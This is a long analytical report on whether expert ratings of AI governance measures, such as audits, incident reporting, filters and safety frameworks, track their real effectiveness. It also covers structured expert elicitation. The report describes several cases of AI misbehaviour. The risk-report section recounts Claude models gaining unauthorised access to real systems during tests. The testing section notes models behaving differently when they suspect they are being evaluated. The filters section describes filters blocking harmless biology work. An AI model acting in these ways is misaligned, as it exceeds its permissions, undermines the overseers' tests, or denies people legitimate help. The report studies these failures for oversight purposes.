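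The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to see the pilot's results before predicting how many people would respond. Seeing the results lowered the predicted share of people answering the question by 16 percentage points among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with research on information technology in government, but changed it by less than half a point among those who said they were familiar with it.

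The specialists may have had a reason for what looks like clinging to a belief. The pilot showed that the calls hadn't changed opinions, but people could still have answered them. A specialist could sensibly treat the result as weak evidence about how many people press a key. The forecasters who saw the pilot results first had also answered the questions in a different order, which may explain some of the change. The two groups did not respond differently to the results on the question of whether households would pick up the phone at all.

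In another part of the experiment, which bears more directly on the outcome chain, the researchers asked some forecasters to think about how many people would respond before predicting the effect on opinions. They expected this to lower the predicted effect by reminding forecasters that an ignored message can't change anyone's mind, but it made no difference. An AI expert asked about the effect of audits may likewise fail to lower their estimate to account for developers who withhold access, even if the expert could list how developers might do so.

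This evidence covers forecasts of only one intervention, which failed, and the experts rated their own familiarity. It is still the most relevant evidence available on how specialists respond to a null result, and it is a reason to doubt that familiarity with a subject helps experts notice sooner when a measure isn't working.

### Reputation and measured corruption

Researchers can compare a country's reputation for corruption with people's experience of it by asking experts how corrupt the country is and asking residents whether they have paid a bribe. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2010) put matching questions to experts and households in eight African countries. The experts greatly overestimated how many people had experienced petty corruption, and their answers had no clear relationship with what households in the different countries reported.

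This failure is more serious than exaggeration because it makes the experts' answers of little use even for ranking the countries. The experts may have relied on each country's general reputation. Some people won't admit to paying a bribe in household reports, but that can explain the results only if people hid far more bribes in some countries than in others.

Benjamin Olken (2009) had a better measure of actual corruption. In more than 600 Indonesian villages, engineers dug samples from newly built roads to estimate what the materials should have cost, and Olken treated the gap between this estimate and what officials said they had spent as missing spending. Villagers' opinions about corruption were only slightly informative. When missing spending was 10% higher, villagers were only 0.8% more likely to believe that the project was corrupt. The villagers weren't experts, so the study doesn't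 test expert judgement, but it shows how weakly perceptions can follow facts even among people who live beside the road.

AI governance may be more like corruption than like the text-message trials in this respect, because experts mostly can't see what they are judging. Few of the people who rated audits in 2023 could have watched one. They could learn how auditing was regarded, and perhaps how companies described it, much more easily than what auditors had missed.

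### When familiarity is good evidence

Familiarity and effectiveness can also go together when a measure is familiar because it worked elsewhere and other people copied it. Uuk and colleagues used past success as a criterion for their list, so it probably includes some measures of this kind.

Suppose there are 100 measures and half of them work. If 60% of the measures that work become well known, but only 30% of those that don't, then 45 measures become well known, and 30 of those (67%) work. Of the 55 obscure measures, 20 (36%) work. An expert who knew nothing else about a measure would therefore be right to prefer a familiar one.

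How far this holds depends on whether people drop the measures that fail. They are likely to when failure is quick and visible, but much less so otherwise. For example, experts kept recommending some heart attack treatments that didn't work, and many organisations still run phishing training. A measure can also work well in the industry that made it famous but badly in another, as incident reporting did when hospitals borrowed it from aviation.

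Even where familiarity is a useful clue, regulators can assess it without experts. Anyone can find out that audits are common in finance and that most AI frameworks recommend them. If expert ratings only reflect how well known each measure is, they add nothing to that. In the example, the experts would be useful if they identified the 15 well-known measures that don't work and the 20 obscure ones that do. The trials described earlier suggest that panels can sometimes do this when they compare specific interventions that are described in detail, but nobody has yet asked a panel of AI governance experts to try.

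### A survey that could separate the two

The existing surveys can't distinguish the two explanations because nearly all of their measures are at least fairly well known and none has a known effect on harm. A better test would include both familiar and unfamiliar measures, with some of each that worked when tested and some that failed. The table gives invented average ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, that would support each explanation.

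| | Familiar, worked | Familiar, failed | Unfamiliar, worked | Unfamiliar, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow effectiveness | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratings follow familiarity | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ratings follow both equally | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

All three explanations predict the same rating in the first column, and most measures in the existing surveys would probably belong in the first or second column. The two middle columns, where a measure's reputation doesn't match its results, would be the most informative.

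The researchers would need measures whose results they know. Some could come from neighbouring fields, such as phishing training, which would count as familiar but largely ineffective. Unfamiliar measures with known results are harder to find, because successful measures tend to become famous. Small laboratory experiments, such as the planted-fault test of auditors suggested earlier, could supply some. The researchers could run the survey after the experiments but before publishing their results.

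The researchers would also have to ask each expert how often they had come across each measure and whether they knew of any test of it. These questions should come after the ratings, so that they don't prompt experts to think about familiarity while judging effectiveness. An expert who has read about the phishing trial and gives the training a low rating is remembering a result rather than predicting one, so the researchers should analyse ratings from experts who knew of a test separately.

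The number of measures would matter more than the number of experts. Average ratings in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of about 0.33 points across the 50 practices. With that spread, a survey would need about 19 familiar and 19 unfamiliar measures to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point gap between them. Ten measures of each of the four kinds would therefore be about enough, and the survey would be no longer than those experts have already completed. Asking hundreds more experts to rate eight measures would not be a substitute, because any peculiarity of those eight would still affect the results.

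A simpler experiment could measure the familiarity effect without any data on how well the measures work. Every expert would read the same description of a measure, but half would see it under its usual name, such as "third-party audit", and half under an invented name. Since the measure would be identical, any consistent difference in ratings would come from the name. With a panel of 76, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about half a point or more for a single measure, so they would have to vary the names of many measures. They would also need descriptions that didn't reveal the usual names, which would be difficult for audits because most experts would recognise them under any name.

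## What is known about how the favoured AI measures perform

Organisations have begun to use some of the measures that experts favour, and outside audits have the longest record. Most of the evidence concerns whether organisations comply and what auditors find. Less of it covers what anyone did about the findings, and very little covers harm.

### New York City's audit law

In July 2023, New York City began requiring yearly bias audits of software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the first law to make companies carry out and publish such audits. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the share of the group that the software selects by the share for the most selected group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US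 regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so it doesn't stop an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 from using the software.

Few audits appeared. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found that 18 (5%) had posted one. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report Gerchick and colleagues cite, and this software often includes automated screening.

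It is unclear how many of the 95% of employers for which no audit was found broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software counts. If only the 18 employers with audits, out of 391, used covered software, all of them complied. If 300 did, 6% complied. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such software, believes the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Some audits are also hard to find, because the city keeps no public register and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

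In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a software vendor's blog. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but that is weak evidence that applicants were content, because only three of investigators' 12 test calls to the city's complaint line reached the right place.

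The audits that employers did publish may also miss discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues report that in an earlier set of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. But many applicants don't state their sex or race, and they show that the ratios could often fall below 0.8 once those applicants are counted. Suppose the software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90. Another 300 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were 100 men, of whom the software selected 50, and 200 women, of whom it selected 20, the ratio for all applicants is (470/1,200)/(550/1,100), or 0.78.

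Overall totals can hide differences between types of job. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for full-time jobs, and the same numbers apply for part-time jobs. The software selects 30 women and 40 men for full-time jobs, and 50 women and 40 men for part-time jobs. It selects 80 of each sex, so the overall ratio is a perfect 1.0, although the ratio for full-time jobs is 0.75. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found a real case of this at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which gives a ratio of about 0.93. A fuller audit found five disparities, including shortlisting ratios of 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. *Applied and Filtered* concludes that New York's system doesn't detect the discrimination it was meant to prevent. Evidence from one Spanish agency can't establish that, but it shows that software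 could pass a New York-style audit and still treat men and women differently.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the software altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. The law's supporters did not intend this. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the people who took over the screening discriminate less than the software did.

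This evidence fits better with the doubts of the RAND panel, which put mandatory audits among the least promising measures. It doesn't refute the experts who told Uuk and colleagues that audits would work, because they were assuming a well-run audit and a competent regulator. The evidence also comes from one city's law on hiring software, and a regulator checking a handful of AI developers for dangerous capabilities would at least know which companies to check.

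### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR takes no payment for the reviews, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR's reviews have led Anthropic to rewrite its reports. During the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both organisations revised their documents several times. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent a revised version three weeks after the original. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research, and expected the company to update the public report. A better-argued report is useful to a regulator, but a company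 can revise its argument without changing how it trains or releases its models.

Two reviews from late 2026 give a better idea of what an outsider can detect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public report made it appear.

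The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's own policy. METR also judged that the public report understated how much progress at Anthropic was accelerating, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Deeper access probably helped METR find this. But the two reviews addressed different questions, so comparing their findings doesn't show how much the access helped.

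The reviews also can't show what share of problems METR catches, because nobody knows how many problems there were in total. A reviewer who finds 4 problems out of 5 would publish the same list as one who finds 4 out of 40.

Anthropic's control over publication makes the record harder to interpret. The company could have vetoed the October review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers see only the reviews that Anthropic chose not to veto, so they can't tell whether a veto right suppresses bad news. For the November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted important evidence from that review. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other developers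 go faster.

The clearest benefit of an outside review came while the company was preparing for it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, when it was assembling transcripts for METR to review in August and came across a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

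Anthropic might have found the fourth incident anyway, and it used its own model to check its models for misconduct. But preparing for an outside review led the company to run a larger search, which is a documented change in its behaviour.

### Risk assessments and the tests behind them

Risk assessments before deployment ranked near the top in both main surveys. These assessments depend heavily on tests of how models behave, so a company that assesses every model could still miss dangers if the tests are poor.

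OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they ignored warnings. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. For this behaviour, the tests were better at ranking models than at showing how often they would misbehave, much as forecasters in the social science trials were better at ranking interventions than at estimating their effects. The tests can therefore help a company choose between two models, but not decide whether either is safe enough to release.

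A test can also measure the wrong thing. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide, where a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for refusing but would fail people who needed help. Ajeya Cotra of METR raises a harder problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. If Cotra is right, requiring every developer to assess this risk would produce documents that no auditor could properly check.

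### Incident reporting

The incident that Anthropic missed took place in January, and the company found it in August. A duty to report incidents within days would not have helped, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic had to search a very large number of records to find the incident, and a smaller developer might not have kept them.

Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Anthropic also strengthened the barriers around its tests, temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, and began monitoring some of the others in real time. These changes are better evidence that companies respond to incidents than that they respond to having to report them, because a company that discovers its model has broken into someone else's systems has reason to fix the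 problem even if it tells nobody.

Reporting helps most when other organisations can act on the information. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so an early warning could have helped any other developer using that partner's tests. To measure how much reporting helps, researchers would have to check whether developers who received a warning found and fixed similar faults sooner than those who didn't.

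California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. As in hospitals, the number of reports won't be a good measure of success. Researchers could learn more from the delay between an incident and its discovery, which was about seven months in Anthropic's case. A falling delay would be a sign that detection was improving, provided companies kept searching old records as thoroughly as before.

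### Safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks and usually include thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting measures that others have already written down.

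These scores measure what companies promise, and a company could do more or less than its framework requires. Many of the criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 survey, so the low scores suggest that, at least two years later, expert support had not yet turned into detailed written commitments. The scores can't test whether experts are right about what works, because a framework scores well partly by containing what experts recommend.

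In the survey on thresholds, experts most favoured letting outsiders verify whether a system had crossed a threshold, but this is where the frameworks are weakest. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and an outsider can't verify that a company has kept such a promise.

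California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make weaker ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

Compliance is hard to judge when the commitments change, as they have in Anthropic's framework. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that its third version is a plan, not a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Critics complained that this version dropped promises to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to two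 more thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

There can be good reasons to revise a threshold as understanding improves. But suppose a company sets a limit of 100 on some measure of danger, then raises it to 150 when its best model reaches 95. If a later model scores 120, the company is still in full compliance, even though the model exceeds the original limit. To judge whether the thresholds limited risk, a researcher would have to compare each model's score with every earlier version of the thresholds.

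### What happened when a model reached a threshold

The best-documented case is the threshold for automated research. In its August report, Anthropic still rated this risk as low, but with less confidence than before because its models had outgrown its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. On 5 November METR published its view that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

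Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that the review contributed, but Anthropic was already planning its own analysis of the speed-up. If METR is right about the July models, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Such a delay would make the threshold much less useful as an early warning, especially since METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before.

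Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence of changed conduct than announcing that a threshold has been met, because it costs a company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access so the partners could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers ways into nearly all major software. In an account that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei attributes the delay to the need for stronger safeguards and doesn't mention a threshold.

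Amodei also writes that many companies secured their systems before models of this kind became widely available. This plausibly reduced harm, but nobody can observe what attackers would have done if the model had come out in February. The experts in Uuk and colleagues' study rated staged release well below audits, but the evidence that staged release changed a company's conduct is at least as good as the evidence that audits did.

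### Filters on what models answer

Developers use filters, often called classifiers, to block dangerous requests and answers. Amodei reports that Anthropic has detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This suggests the filters detect something, but doesn't show how much harm they prevent. Some of those blocked would have failed anyway, as most novices did in the Active Site trial even with unfiltered models. Others may have switched to another model.

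Filters also block legitimate work. Amodei says that a filter that misses very few dangerous requests will raise many false alarms, so many that biologists joke about the filters. False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives ten million questions about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. A regulator who counted only the dangerous questions stopped would overlook the harmless ones blocked.

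Anthropic also disclosed in August that a gap in its filters had gone unnoticed for 11 months. It then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". During those 11 months, an inspector with a checklist would have recorded that the company used filters, and an expert who rated filters highly would have assumed that they worked as described.

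Researchers could compare harm during such a gap with harm afterwards, but the harm is so rare that 11 months without any would provide almost no evidence either way.

### Whistleblowers

Most of Uuk and colleagues' experts thought protecting whistleblowers would be effective. Several employees of AI companies have spoken out, mostly by leaving. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and argued publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz credits the earlier departure of an employee named Coxon with prompting others in the industry to call for slower development.

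These cases suggest that insiders notice problems and that their warnings can influence debate. They are poor evidence about legal protection, because people who resign in public have already decided to accept the consequences. Protection is meant for people who would otherwise stay silent, and these cases do not show how many such people there are. A better test would compare how often employees raise concerns in places with and without legal protection, and how often those concerns prove justified. An increase in reports alone would not show whether companies had become safer or more dangerous.

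### Ratings and results side by side

The table shows the experts' ratings alongside the furthest step of the outcome chain for which these cases provide evidence. Percentages are the share of experts who agreed, and ranges cover the four risks that Uuk and colleagues asked about.

| Measure | Expert rating | Furthest step with evidence | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and reviews | 98% in 2023; 62–87% in 2024 | Changed conduct | Few employers published audits in New York. Anthropic revised its reports after METR's reviews and widened a search for incidents |
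| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | Detection | OpenAI's tests ranked models usefully on one behaviour but misjudged how often they would misbehave |
| Incident reporting | 70–91% | Changed conduct | Two companies changed their training after incidents, but the part played by reporting is unclear |
| Pausing at dangerous capabilities | 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2 | Detection | Anthropic declared a threshold met, possibly months late |
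| Monitoring of models in use, including filters | 98% in 2023 | Detection | Anthropic blocked suspected misuse but missed a gap for 11 months |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | Detection | Former employees publicised problems, mostly after resigning |
| Staged release | 58% on average | Changed conduct | Anthropic held back a class of models for about four months |

A measure shown to have changed conduct hasn't necessarily done more good than one shown only to have detected something, because the evidence depends largely on where people looked and what companies chose to disclose. Anthropic appears in most of the rows, partly because it publishes a lot about its own failures. A company that published nothing would provide no evidence of failure, but its safeguards would be no better as a result.

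### Why nobody can yet calculate a correlation

Testing whether ratings predict effectiveness would require measured effects for many AI measures. The table lists seven measures but no measured effects on harm. Even if researchers had perfect results for all seven, an observed correlation of 0.5 between ratings and effects would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. They would need around 29 measures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

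Comparison groups are also missing. Careful companies are probably more likely to hire auditors and, like the hospitals that completed checklist training, might have done better anyway. Audits can also look less effective than they are, because an audited company may discover incidents that an unaudited company would never notice.

Companies also tend to adopt several measures at about the same time. Suppose incidents depend on audits and reporting like this:

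$$\text{incidents} = a - b_1 \times \text{audits} - b_2 \times \text{reporting}$$

Here *a* is the number of incidents without either measure, and *b₁* and *b₂* are the numbers of incidents that each measure prevents. Each measure counts as 1 if a company has adopted it and 0 if it hasn't. If every company adopts both measures at the same time and incidents fall by 30, we can infer only that *b₁* + *b₂* = 30. Audits might have prevented all 30 and reporting none, or the reverse. Data from more companies would help only if some adopted one measure without the other.

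Serious harms are too rare for most comparisons to detect, as with the filter gap, and different measures prevent different kinds of harm. The experts did not rate most of the measures that companies use. Uuk and colleagues' panel rated audits as they would work under a competent regulator, so comparing that rating with New York's results requires a large adjustment for enforcement.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few systematic comparisons between expert judgement and governance. It compares the attention each sector received in 684 US federal documents with how vulnerable Saeri and colleagues' panel thought the sector was. Finance and healthcare, which the panel rated as highly vulnerable, received less attention than public administration and national security. Government attention therefore doesn't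 closely follow expert concern, but the comparison doesn't establish which of the two is right. Many of the documents were also proposals that may never have become law, and Hung and colleagues caution that extensive coverage doesn't guarantee effective governance.

### Events that could supply data

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Because all six face the same deadline, a before-and-after comparison will be hard to interpret. A comparison between companies would be more useful if some gave their auditors much deeper access than others. But there are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the three with deep access all did better than the other three, this would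 happen by chance one time in 20.

The agreement could still help to answer how many problems auditors miss. If a company's internal team and its outside auditor search for problems separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total:

$$\text{total problems} \approx \frac{\text{found by auditor} \times \text{found by internal team}}{\text{found by both}}$$

If the auditor finds 20 problems, the internal team finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10, or 30. The auditor would have found two-thirds of the total, including ten problems that the internal team missed. The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. If both find mainly the obvious problems, the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too low. The companies would also have to write their lists before seeing the auditor's.

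Anthropic has given a team from METR the same access as its employees, which could show what reviewers find when they don't depend on a company's written report. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes one security specialist who objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company, since reading the internal documents alone would take most of their time. Another welcomes the arrangement and hopes it becomes standard. The team's size is a fair concern, and researchers could study it by checking whether a larger team finds new problems or mostly the same ones.

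New York may provide results sooner. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive checks. Researchers could return to the same 391 employers and count how many now publish audits. A large increase from 18 would be good evidence that enforcement matters, because many employers are unlikely to have started using such software at just that moment. Researchers would need data on who gets the jobs to tell whether hiring had become fairer.

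Each of these events will produce numbers that experts could forecast, such as how many problems the auditors find in their first year and what share of them the companies fix. To compare ratings with results, researchers should ask the same experts for both a rating and a forecast before the auditors publish anything.

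## Whether structured elicitation makes expert judgement more accurate

The way researchers ask for such forecasts can affect their accuracy. The main surveys of AI governance measures collected quick answers and gave every expert's answer equal weight. In structured elicitation, which takes longer, researchers may ask experts for ranges instead of ratings, test them on questions with known answers, or have them compare reasons and answer again. Some of these steps have improved experts' combined answers in other fields, but the gains are moderate. The best-documented method also relies on test questions, which are hard to write for AI governance because the field has so few results.

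### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Researchers write test questions about the experts' own field, using answers that the researchers know, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For every question, including the ones of real interest, each expert gives three values. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the highest. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

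The researchers then calculate two scores. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives a formula equivalent to

$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ge 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *pₖ* is the share of true answers that should fall in interval *k*, and *sₖ* is the share that did. The chi-squared variable χ²₃, with three degrees of freedom, describes how large the sum tends to be by chance.

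An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the other score, *I*, rewards narrow ones:

$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

In this formula, *rᵢₖ* is the fraction of all plausible answers to question *i* that interval *k* covers. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the researchers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

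Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, each about how many of 100 planted faults a different auditor found. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three values for every question, and the researchers apply no cut-off.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Values given | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
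| Calibration, *C* | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness, *I* | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| *C* × *I* | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 62% | 38% |

Eight of the ten answers fell within A's ranges, close to the nine expected, but only six fell within B's. B still gets 38% of the weight because B's ranges are a third as wide as A's. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the two experts' probabilities. If A gives a 30% chance that the next auditor will find between 40 and 60 faults and B gives 90%, the combined forecast is 0.62 × 30% + 0.38 × 90%, or 53%.

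If the correct answers to two more questions had fallen outside B's ranges, one above and one below, B's calibration score would have dropped to 0.002 and B's weight to 1%. With only ten questions, a couple of answers can determine whether an expert gets any meaningful weight.

### How performance weights compare with equal weights

Researchers rarely learn the answer to the question they care about in time to check the method, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked it on test questions they had held back when setting the weights. In a study with ten test questions, they used eight to set the weights and two to check the combined forecast, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting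 with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

The performance-weighted forecasts outperformed the equal-weighted ones because they were more precise, although they were less well calibrated. On the held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. But Colson and Cooke found that they were about twice as informative, roughly equivalent to halving the width of a 90% range. That precision could help a regulator choose between two measures, while a regulator preparing for the worst case might prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges.

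The comparison could favour performance weights because it uses the same product of *C* and *I* that sets them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier tests, which also reused the questions that had set the weights. Holding back questions avoids the reuse but leaves the measure the same. Performance weights also did well on a simpler measure, though. Colson and Cooke report that when Eggstaff and colleagues tested the method on held-back questions, the middle value of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth 74% of the time.

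Earlier tests had mixed results. Robert Clemen, a critic of the method, held back one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight. If researchers remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail is only 32%. Holding back a fifth of the questions probably causes some of the same bias. Calleo points out that the test can also be biased in favour of performance weights if all the questions are related, because experts who happened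 to be right about one shared trend do well on both the questions used to set the weights and the questions held back.

Much of the improvement in single-number forecasts doesn't require test questions. Cooke and colleagues used a simple average of the experts' middle values as the benchmark, since this is how most people combine best guesses. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, then taking the middle value of the result, reduced the typical error by about 32%. Using performance weights instead of equal ones brought the reduction to 39%.

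For example, a panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the medians of both combined forecasts were close to the true figure of 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot but have much less effect on the median of a combined forecast. A survey of AI experts could ask for ranges at little extra cost.

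### Doubts about the test questions

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Clemen's suggestion that the method probably needs more than ten test questions, and notes that each extra question takes more of the experts' time. The 33 studies used between seven and 17 questions. Even with 16, the weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of them received all the weight in some sets and none in others.

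Related questions provide less evidence about an expert's calibration than the same number of independent questions. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 test questions were about terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rose unexpectedly around the world, a well-calibrated expert could look wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions were worth about 11 independent ones, though the estimate ranges from 8 to 15 under other assumptions. The standard method gave one expert in this study 98% of the weight, and Calleo's correction reduced that to 85%. In simulations with related questions, the standard calibration score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%.

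Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts who do best on the test are better or just luckier by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better across a set of test questions, at least in many panels.

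That doesn't show that the same experts will be better on the question of interest. Shuffling can rule out fatigue or distraction as the cause of the differences, but both halves of the comparison are still test questions.

### Revision and discussion

Delphi studies let experts revise their answers after seeing the group's, but don't test the experts. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss their evidence and how they interpreted the question, then answer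 again in private, without having to agree. The facilitator averages the final answers.

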